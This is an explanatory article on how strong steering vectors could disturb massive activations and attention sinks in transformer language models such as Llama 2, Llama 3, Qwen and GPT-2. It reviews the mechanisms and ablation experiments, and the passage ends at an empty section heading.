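# How large steering vectors disturb massive activations and attention sinks in language models

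## What are massive activations, attention sinks and steering vectors?

A language model such as Llama or Qwen reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In most such models, a handful of internal numbers at one or two tokens grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these numbers massive activations. Much of the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, also goes to the same tokens regardless of their meaning. Tokens that draw attention in this way are called attention sinks. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the model's internal state while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. Massive activations are part of that same state, so a large enough steering vector might disturb them.

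### The residual stream

These models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries, or channels, and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update F and adds it:

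h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Each block changes the residual stream only by adding to it, so what one block adds stays there until a later block adds its opposite. The same is true of anything added from outside the model, such as a steering vector.

RMSNorm is a rescaling step that each block applies to its input. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper version of an older method. For a vector h with d channels, it divides each entry by the root mean square of all of them and multiplies by a learned weight w:

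RMSNorm(h)_j = w_j · h_j / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

(Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Doubling the length of h does not change the output. A block's input therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream but not its length, and the effect of an added vector on that direction depends on the vector's length relative to h. One huge entry in h also shrinks all the others in the output. With the weights at 1, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 100) into roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2).

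### Attention

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. From each token's normalised vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Each comparison is a dot product divided by the square root of the key's length in channels, and it gives a score s, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

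weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

The weights are all positive and always sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. If a hundred tokens have equal scores, each gets 1 per cent of the attention. If one of them scores 5 points above the rest, it gets about 60 per cent.

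### Attention sinks

Researchers first described attention sinks while trying to reduce the memory that chatbots need for long conversations. A chatbot must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this makes the model's predictions much worse. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

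The meaning of those four tokens did not matter, since perplexity was 5.60 with line breaks in their place. Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention of Llama 2 7B and found that, beyond the first two layers, the heads attended heavily to the initial token. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. The first tokens are convenient targets for that attention because every later token can attend to them. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front of every text, and in those models it is the usual sink.

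They also trained small models from scratch, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model's perplexity rose from 18.01 to 1,235 when the sink token was removed from memory, whereas an ordinary model that lost its first tokens rose only to 27.87. So a model can come to depend very heavily on a single token. Steering differs from deleting a token, though, because it leaves every token in place and changes only the activations.

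### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, first described these outsized numbers as massive activations. Their working definition is a value in the residual stream that is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude. In one short text, the four largest values in Llama 2 7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. Those four were the only massive activations among some 40,000 numbers at that layer. Larger models can have larger values, and those in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), values in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the limit of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,000, and became infinities.

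Massive activations occur in very regular locations. In Llama 2 7B they occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, called massive channels, whatever the input. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest averaged 2,557 over a hundred texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. The tokens that carry them depend more on the model. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token carries them, while in Llama 2 7B the first full stop or line break does too. Mistral 7B also has them at other punctuation and at words with little content, such as "and" or "of".

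Sun and colleagues also noticed that attention concentrates on these same tokens once the massive activations have appeared. The usual explanation is that the huge values give a token a distinctive, nearly constant key that many queries match, but *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* questions whether massive activations are the main cause of the sink.

Massive activations and attention sinks both persist in recent models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied both in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In all seven models probed, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed at the first position. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported massive activations in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and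 Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All of these models have open weights, so anyone can inspect their internals. No comparable results are public for the closed models of the largest laboratories.

### Steering vectors

To steer a model is to replace the residual stream h, at some chosen layer, with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a multiplier that the user sets. A negative α pushes the other way. No retraining is involved.

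The vector usually comes from a contrast. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". A single pair is noisy, because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the one of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one matching the target behaviour and one matching its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter for both versions, subtracted, and took the mean:

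v = average over pairs of (h with the matching answer − h with the opposite answer)

The question is the same on both sides, so most of its contribution cancels, leaving whatever separates the two behaviours. This difference-of-means method also works on free text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, averaged the residual stream over 500 generated passages that showed a trait such as joy, then subtracted the average over 500 that did not.

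Steering works as intended at modest strengths. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from one's developers, and tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1, and 0.45 with α = −1.

### Relative strength

The coefficient α alone is a poor measure of how strongly a model is being steered, because steering vectors differ in length and the length of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the effective size of a raw vector added at a raw coefficient depends unpredictably on both lengths. A more useful measure is relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual-stream vector it is added to. At a relative strength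 of 1, the added vector is as long as the residual-stream vector, which carries what the model has computed for that token so far.

This can be done in two ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so every steered token receives the same addition. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the addition to each token's own length, with relative strengths from 0 to 1. The choice hardly matters except for tokens with massive activations.

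The choice of rule matters a great deal at the sink. The lengths here are rough estimates from the Llama 2 7B figures, not measurements. A token with values of 2,622 and 1,547 has a residual-stream vector about 3,000 long. An ordinary token, with most of its values well below 1, has one a few tens long, say 30. Adding a fixed vector of length 30 then gives a relative strength of 1 at the ordinary token but only 0.01 at the sink. Under the per-token rule, a relative strength of 1 means adding a vector of length 3,000 to the sink. Averaging can also mislead, because including the sink in a text of a hundred tokens roughly doubles the average length. An addition with a relative strength of 0.5 by that average therefore has a strength of about 1 at nearly every token.

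### What too much steering looks like

Stronger steering produces worse text, as nearly everyone who has increased the steering vector's multiplier has seen. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers they used because both human readers and GPT-4 judged that larger ones degraded the text.

Repetition is the most familiar symptom. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models that were writing summaries and found that high strengths consistently caused repetition. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English into Chinese and found that repetition rose with strength, especially when the vector was added to later layers. A model could write reliably in Chinese and still repeat itself. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports repeated words and phrases, runs of punctuation,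 and formatting that continues without any content. Automated graders sometimes count such output as successful steering, which is a reason to be cautious about success rates at high strength.

A large steering vector may also weaken the prompt's influence on the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when concepts were injected into Anthropic's Claude models at high strengths, the model became consumed by the injected concept, and at still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar results for Llama and Qwen, whose answers became garbled, off-topic or hallucinated. Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined next-token probabilities. With a vector for joy and α at 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for some settings the top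 token was a dash or a full stop. They also proved that as α grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt.

Steering does less obvious damage long before any of this happens. Raj chose steering settings that appeared to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on any of three standard benchmarks, then tested them on new questions. Only 37.5 per cent of the settings still shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did.

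These observations are all of outputs, so they don't establish the cause. A model might repeat itself and forget the prompt because its attention heads have stopped fetching information from the right tokens, or because the added vector outweighs everything the heads bring back, even if attention works perfectly. Damage to the attention sink is a plausible cause because so many heads rely on the sink, and because it depends on a few numbers in the vector that steering changes. It remains unclear how much of the failure under strong steering comes from this damage.

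## How do a few channels hold attention on one token?

A steering vector can disturb an attention sink only by interfering with something the sink depends on. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one that named massive activations in 2024) traced these dependencies in Llama and Qwen models, from the weights of one early block to the attention of the heads after it. Their measurements and the others that follow come from models running without steering vectors, so any implications for steering are deductions.

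### Writing the values and cancelling them

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, two in each of its 32 layers. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, writes the massive activations. Before this block runs, the first token's vector is about as long as any other token's. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, removes the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign into the same channels. Sun and colleagues call block 4 a step-up block and block 62 a step-down block. Some models use more than one block for a step. Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, has its step-up block at 14 and two step-down blocks at 70 and 72.

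The values in the massive channels persist through the middle blocks without needing to be maintained, and these blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than what is already there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, where the length of the first token's vector jumps at layer 7 and then stays almost constant through the middle of the network.

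### The amplifier

How can one block produce numbers in the thousands from an input that RMSNorm has just scaled down? In these models a feed-forward block computes

F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Here x is the normalised vector of one token. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn x into a longer list of numbers. The block multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the ⊙ sign), and W_down converts the result into an update for the residual stream. SiLU is the smooth function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which returns roughly z when z is large and positive and roughly zero when z is large and negative.

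Suppose for a moment that SiLU returned its input unchanged. Every entry of the product would then be one weighted sum of the channels of x multiplied by another, so each output channel k would be a quadratic function of x. Such a function has a symmetric matrix S_k behind it:

F(x)_k ≈ xᵀ S_k x

For most channels, no direction in S_k stands out. For the massive channels of Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that one eigenvalue λ_k is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Only the part of x that lies along the matching eigenvector s then matters:

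F(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s, and d is the number of channels. The second form holds because RMSNorm gives every x the same length, √d, once its learned weights have been folded into the matrices that follow. The block is therefore a directional quadratic amplifier. Its output depends on how closely the input lines up with s, the trigger direction, and grows with the square of that alignment.

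In a space with 4,096 dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a vector in a random direction, so the block writes about λ_k into channel k. It writes 4,096 times as much for a vector exactly along s, and still 1,024 times as much for a vector at 60 degrees to s.

All the massive channels have nearly the same trigger direction, so they rise together in fixed proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four values from Llama 2 7B given earlier, which come from two channels at two tokens, fit this well. The ratio between the two channels is 1.69 at one token (2,622 to 1,547) and 1.68 at the other (802 to 477).

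The cause is a few abnormally large entries in W_down that lead to the massive channels, together with the nearly parallel rows of W_gate and W_up that feed those entries. Because the rows are nearly parallel, the product of their outputs is close to a square. Sun and colleagues found matrices S_k this large only in step-up and step-down blocks.

### Why the first token sets it off

On this account, a token becomes a sink because the early attention blocks turn its vector towards the trigger direction. This is almost certain to happen to the first token. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends to itself with a weight of exactly 1. The attention block then multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every prompt, and training has shaped that matrix to turn nearly any token's vector towards the trigger direction.

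This explains why almost every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations in first position but rarely does so later in a text. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens don't develop them in first position. Across models, most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings (the vectors a model starts from) are still close to their random initial values.

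Full stops and line breaks can reach the trigger direction even in the middle of a text. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned weights of the early RMSNorm steps, so they are unusually large after normalisation. This makes many early heads attend from the full stop mostly to itself, whatever came before it. The full stop is then nearly as isolated from other tokens as the first token is, and the same fixed matrices move it in the same direction.

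Shi and colleagues report that RMSNorm also contributes at the step-up block itself. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's largest entries fall in channels where the learned weights are large, so normalisation makes its vector much longer than those of other tokens just before the feed-forward block amplifies it. They found that the feed-forward block produces most of the effect and that the normalisation weights regulate its scale.

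### From huge values to a constant key

RMSNorm scales down values in the thousands before they reach the attention heads, and the scaled values are more useful for building a sink. The token with 2,622 and 1,547 in its massive channels and typical values of 0.2 elsewhere has a root mean square of about 48. With the learned weights at 1, RMSNorm turns the two massive values into about 55 and 33, and the typical value into 0.004. The other token, with 802 and 477, has a root mean square of about 15, and its massive values also become about 55 and 33.

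So the heads receive almost the same vector from two tokens whose massive activations differ by a factor of three. The vector is sparse because only the massive channels are far from zero, and nearly constant because their proportions are fixed. Information about the token's identity is in the other channels and has almost vanished. Sun and colleagues checked this by comparing massive-activation tokens with one another in Llama 2 7B. The tokens' directions varied before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities approached 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's direction in Qwen3-4B was also nearly identical for different inputs. A shared starting embedding cannot be the reason, because Qwen3-4B has no BOS token.

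Beyond a certain size, larger massive activations do little to concentrate attention further, because the massive channels already dominate the normalised vector and more growth barely changes it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the share of heads that gave one early token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. When they switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the massive activations grew from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of such heads fell from 46 to 34 per cent.

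For the same reason, the sink has some protection against steering. An added vector with a relative strength of 0.01 at the sink, as in the earlier estimate, can turn the sink's vector by at most about 0.6 degrees.

A head computes the sink's key by multiplying this vector by its key matrix. Because the vector has only a few non-zero entries, the key is a combination of a few rows of the matrix. Sun and colleagues found that sink keys usually occupied one or two of a head's 128 dimensions and hardly changed from prompt to prompt.

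### The logit gap

A constant key is not enough to hold attention. The queries of ordinary tokens must also match it better than they match the other keys. If the sink's score exceeds the score of each of n other tokens by g points, its share of the attention, the sink mass, is

sink mass = e^g / (e^g + n)

With 1,000 other tokens, a sink mass of 0.9 takes a logit gap of about 9 points. With 100 others it takes about 7.

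According to Sun and colleagues, a head becomes a sink head when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed sink key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both, so attention depends on content. They illustrate this with two-dimensional maps of the queries and keys of one sink head and one ordinary head. This evidence is only suggestive, because such maps distort distances.

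Their training experiments support the account better. When they increased the size of each head from 8 dimensions to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4 to 46 per cent. The account predicts this rise because larger heads have more room to keep the sink key apart from all the others.

Direct measurements of keys also suggest that the sink's key matches queries in direction. A dot product can be large because the vectors are long or because they point in similar directions. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and several other models, the BOS token's key is shorter than other keys, so length cannot explain its high scores. The BOS token's keys also form a compact cluster away from those of ordinary tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports the same combination of short keys and close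 alignment in multimodal models. Setting the single largest entry of the sink key to zero substantially reduced attention to the sink across layers, which shows that this widespread attention pattern can depend on very few numbers in each head.

The gap between the attention score of BOS and those of other tokens can be calculated from the attention weights that Liu and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, because the ratio of two attention weights is e raised to the difference between their scores. In contexts of 8,000 tokens, where BOS received about 80 per cent of a head's attention, it received about 52 times as much as the next most attended token, which is a difference of about 4 points. Where BOS received about 40 per cent, the ratio was 16 and the difference under 3 points. The average token was much further behind, by about 10 points in the first case. A disturbance that raised the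 second most attended token's score by 4 points would therefore be enough to make it about equal to that of BOS in the first case.

Massive activations keep the sink key steady. The queries lack this protection because they come from ordinary tokens, whose vectors are short.

### Why attending to the sink changes so little

Models can send most of their attention to a sink token that carries no information about the text, but this has little effect because the sink's value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the sink's value with the typical value in the same head across five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio of the sink's length to the typical length was between 0.05 and 0.30. The sink's key and value come from the same near-constant vector, so a value matrix that makes the value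 short in one prompt makes it short in all of them.

Liu and colleagues give a simple bound on what such a head can write. If the sink mass is at least 1 − δ, the sink's value has length at most ε, and no other value is longer than V, then

length of output ≤ ε + δV

If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as V and the sink receives 0.9 of the attention, the head's output is at most a fifth of V. The head adds this output to the residual stream, so it barely changes the token's vector. Liu and colleagues also measured head outputs and found that heads with high attention to BOS wrote much less to the residual stream.

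Conversely, a lemma by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, shows that if a head gives nearly all its attention to one token and still writes almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long one. They call this a no-op sink, after the computer instruction that does nothing. In a broadcast sink, by contrast, the value vector has ordinary length and the head sends the same information to every token. They found both kinds in vision transformers, which process images. The short value vectors measured in language models suggest that the sinks in those models are no-op sinks.

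The sink's value vector is short, but it still affects the model's output. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that it tends to point away from other tokens' values, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas ordinary values have about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues report similar negative figures. Cunningham and Muça Cirone then shrank the sink's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and let the model compute its attention weights as usual. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. This suggests that the sink is more than a place to discard attention, since removing an already short value should otherwise have made little difference.

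Their explanation is that even a sink head gives a little attention to many ordinary tokens. Those tokens' values point roughly the same way, so their small contributions add up to a drift, which the sink's opposing value partly cancels. A head's output should then be shortest at a sink mass somewhat below 1, where the two offset each other best, as it was in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect can be small. In their formula, if the sink value is one fifth as long as the others and has a cosine of −0.2 with them, the output is shortest at a sink mass of 0.93, but only about 7 per cent shorter than at 1.

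If steering makes a head lose its sink, the head becomes active because its attention has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors are several times longer than the sink's. The sink's small opposing contribution also disappears.

### What the sink is for

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. A model needs attention to mix information between tokens, but each layer adds to the mixing done by earlier layers. With enough layers or a long enough text, the vectors of different tokens can become too similar for the model to distinguish. A head that attends to a token with a short value vector mixes almost nothing, so sinks let a model switch heads off when they aren't needed.

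They make this precise by asking how much a small change in the input vector of token i can alter the final vector of token j. Information can travel from i to j along many paths, stopping at a different token in each layer. For a model with L layers they prove a bound of the form

sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path)

where C limits how much any single layer can magnify a change. The weight of each step adds up the attention from all heads, plus a term for the residual stream, which carries a token's own vector forward. Attention that goes to the sink is not available for steps between ordinary tokens. With a single head and a sink mass of 0.8, each such step has a weight of at most 0.2, and two in a row have at most 0.04. The bound takes the attention weights as given and ignores the way a change in the input would alter them.

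In one example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the text and BOS has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere.

To test the wider claim, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the difference through the layers. Without BOS at the front, the change spread much further to other tokens, and the attention patterns became smoother. Some of the extra spreading may have occurred because Gemma was running outside the conditions it was trained for. In a small model that they had trained with BOS always in first position, removing BOS eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to a very poor 7.56. Even so, the Gemma experiment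 is one of the closest to a test of what happens to mixing when a sink fails.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads to mix with. In Llama 3.1, 46 per cent of heads gave BOS at least 80 per cent of their attention in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73 per cent in the 70 billion model and 78 per cent in the 405 billion model. If sinks limit mixing, the largest models rely on them most.

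The evidence on text length is less consistent. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and, as they had expected, found almost no sinks with training texts of 128 tokens and many more with longer ones. Sun and colleagues found that the maximum length hardly mattered in their 7-billion-parameter models, where 42 per cent of heads had a sink with texts of up to 256 tokens and 46 per cent with up to 4,096. Including short contexts in training did matter. When they left predictions with fewer than 1,024 tokens of context out of the training objective, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by giving them a way to ignore distant ones.

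The two groups disagree about which texts cause sinks to form, and their experiments are hard to compare because they used models of different sizes. They agree that a sink reduces the information a head brings in from other tokens. Sun and colleagues add that models trained with an explicit gate on each head, set by the current token's vector, have almost no sinks and predict text equally well.

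*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. Normalisation could explain the second effect. A full stop that serves as a sink still takes in information from earlier tokens, but its massive activations are in the hundreds or thousands, so RMSNorm shrinks that information to almost nothing when it rescales the vector. The sink therefore has little information about the text to pass on.

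This division of labour would explain an otherwise odd result in the same paper. After massive activations were suppressed, removing the sink's value vector restored the attention sink. Without a value vector, the sink can't add anything to other tokens, so it would stay uninformative even without massive activations.

### How general is this account?

Sun and colleagues explained the amplifier in detail for Llama 2 7B and say that other models share the broad mechanism but differ in the details. Mao and colleagues dispute one premise of this explanation, that SiLU returns its input nearly unchanged for tokens with massive activations. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models. If the premise held, the cosine similarity between input and output and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1.

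| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

By their reading, only Llama 2 7B comes close, and the two Qwen-family models at the bottom are far off. They propose instead that a single fixed channel of the step-up block's input acts as a gate. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the block's output grows with the square of the value and takes the shape of a few columns of W_down that already have the massive pattern. They could trigger massive activations by setting that channel artificially.

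The two accounts differ less than they appear to in the table. In both, a feed-forward block responds quadratically to one feature of its input, and a single channel is just a direction along one axis. The derivation in terms of S_k fails when many of the numbers entering SiLU are negative, because SiLU sets those nearly to zero and so removes them from the sum, but the remaining numbers still produce a square.

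In the formula with cos²θ, an input pointing exactly opposite to the trigger direction works as well as one pointing along it. Sign matters in Mao and colleagues' account, however, because reversing the input closes the gates that were open. Only one sign triggers massive activations in each of their models, positive in the three Llama-based models and negative in the two Qwen models. A steering vector that overlapped with the gating channel would therefore have different effects depending on whether α was positive or negative.

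Older architectures form sinks differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings and a constant vector, the query bias, to the queries of each head. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive activations, and that the key matrices align the result with the query bias. Every query then scores highly against the first token, whatever that token is.

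In the GPT-2 layers studied, the first token received 56 per cent of the attention from later tokens. Removing the query bias reduced this to 25 per cent, and giving the first token the second token's position vector reduced it to 2 per cent. Zeroing the three parts of the key matrices that read the massive channels reduced it to 37 per cent, while doing the same for three random channels changed nothing. So massive channels matter in GPT-2 too, but they are only part of the mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models lack each of these components and still have sinks.

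It is also uncertain whether massive activations lead to attention sinks or the other way around. The order in which they appear during a single pass through a model fits the account of Sun and colleagues. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. During training, however, sinks may lead to massive activations. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that a sink concentrates the training signal on one token and that massive activations develop in response.

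Models can also be trained to have strong sinks with hardly any massive activations, and clamping the massive channels in trained models has different effects in different architectures. We therefore can't predict from the Llama 2 7B mechanism alone how much attention the sink token would lose if steering damaged a model's massive activations.

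## What breaks when the massive activations are removed?

Several groups have removed massive activations from language models, leaving the other channels unchanged, and measured the damage. None of them used a steering vector, which changes many channels at once and usually leaves the massive activations in place. Their experiments still show how much a model depends on the values that a large steering vector might disturb, and whether removing those values also removes the attention sink.

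### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, and let the later layers run as usual. The model's perplexity became infinite on all three collections of text they tested. Its average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, which is below the 40 per cent or so expected from random guessing, since three of the benchmarks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. In Llama 2 13B, which has only two massive activations, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

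Sun and colleagues then replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts. The 7B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy at 68.94 per cent. So the massive activations have to be roughly the right size, but they needn't carry any information about the text. The researchers compare them to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add to their computations.

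We can only deduce what this means for steering. The largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, and the model evidently does not use that variation. A steering vector of length 30, as in the earlier estimate, can change any one channel by at most 30, so adding it to the sink should do little harm by changing the massive activations themselves. A vector scaled up to the sink's length of about 3,000 is more dangerous because it could cancel the massive activations if it pointed the opposite way.

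Perplexity and accuracy alone can't show whether the model failed because its attention heads lost their sink or because later blocks depended on the massive values for something else.

### Clamping the channels at every layer

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li measured attention as well as loss in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. In each model, Li held the three channels with the largest massive activations (788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama-3-8B) at zero, or at their median for each layer, throughout the model. Li did the same to three random channels for comparison.

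| Model | Attention to BOS, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Removing the massive activations made all three models useless. GPT-2's loss rose by 4.5, which multiplied its perplexity by about 90, because loss here is the logarithm of perplexity. Llama-3-8B did worse than if it had given all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of 11.8. Clamping random channels instead raised the loss by at most 0.18.

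Only Llama-3-8B lost its sink. Attention to BOS collapsed from layer 3 onwards, and the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely a token's attention is spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. Raising e to these values gives the equivalent number of equally attended tokens, which rose from about 4 to about 47. The shares of attention going to the current token (0.047 to 0.044) and the previous token (0.046 to 0.040) barely changed. Li concludes that the massive channels carry the sink and nothing else in the attention pattern, and that the freed attention spreads out instead of concentrating on a new token.

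These figures could also mean that attention had become almost completely even. The texts in the study were 128 tokens long. If every token divided its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens, the entropy averaged over all positions would be 3.88 nats, and the average share of attention would be 0.042 for BOS, 0.042 for the token itself and 0.035 for the previous token. The clamped model was close to all four values. If Li's averages cover every position, the steady shares for the token itself and the previous token don't show that useful attention survived.

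Li also measured how much a difference between tokens could grow when a head's attention matrix was applied repeatedly, before averaging removed it. This measure, called a Kreiss constant, was 1.41 in Llama-3-8B with the sink in place, meaning that differences hardly grew. Clamping the model raised it to 7.44, roughly the level for attention with its learned pattern scrambled. This fits Barbero and colleagues' argument that sinks limit how far a change at one token spreads.

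The GPT-2 and Pythia results matter most for interpreting strong steering because both models kept their sinks and still lost nearly all ability to predict text. Something other than a missing sink must have ruined them. One possible cause is that Li clamped the channels at every token, which also erased whatever ordinary tokens stored there. In Llama-3-8B, the sink damage and this other damage occurred together, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the loss. A steered model with a high loss may therefore still have healthy sinks, and the only way to find out is to measure its attention.

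Li attributes the difference between the models to their architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the whole of each query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean across channels. This is only a reasonable guess, because the three models also differ in size and training. The clamping test also used only eight texts and the top three channels in each model.

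### A smaller change to GPT-2

In GPT-2, a much smaller change to one of the same channels does affect attention. Channel 447 holds the largest massive activation at the first token. On a short test prompt, scaling this channel up slightly just after normalisation raises attention to the first token in 99.9 per cent of heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11, and scaling it down has the opposite effect.

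Slightly rescaling this channel weakens the sink, but deleting it along with two others does not, probably because the two changes happen at different stages. Clamping removes the huge values before normalisation. This makes the first token's vector much shorter, so normalisation enlarges the remaining values, which may be enough to keep the token's key distinctive. Rescaling happens after normalisation and leaves the other channels unchanged, so nothing compensates for it. The GPT-2 result of Ran-Milo and colleagues fits this explanation, because zeroing parts of the key matrices also takes effect after normalisation, and it weakened the sink.

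Steering vectors are added to the residual stream before normalisation. So if the explanation is right, the clamping experiment is the better guide to what steering would do in GPT-2, and GPT-2's attention sink should be fairly hard to remove by disturbing the massive channels.

### Edits that weaken the sink and do no harm

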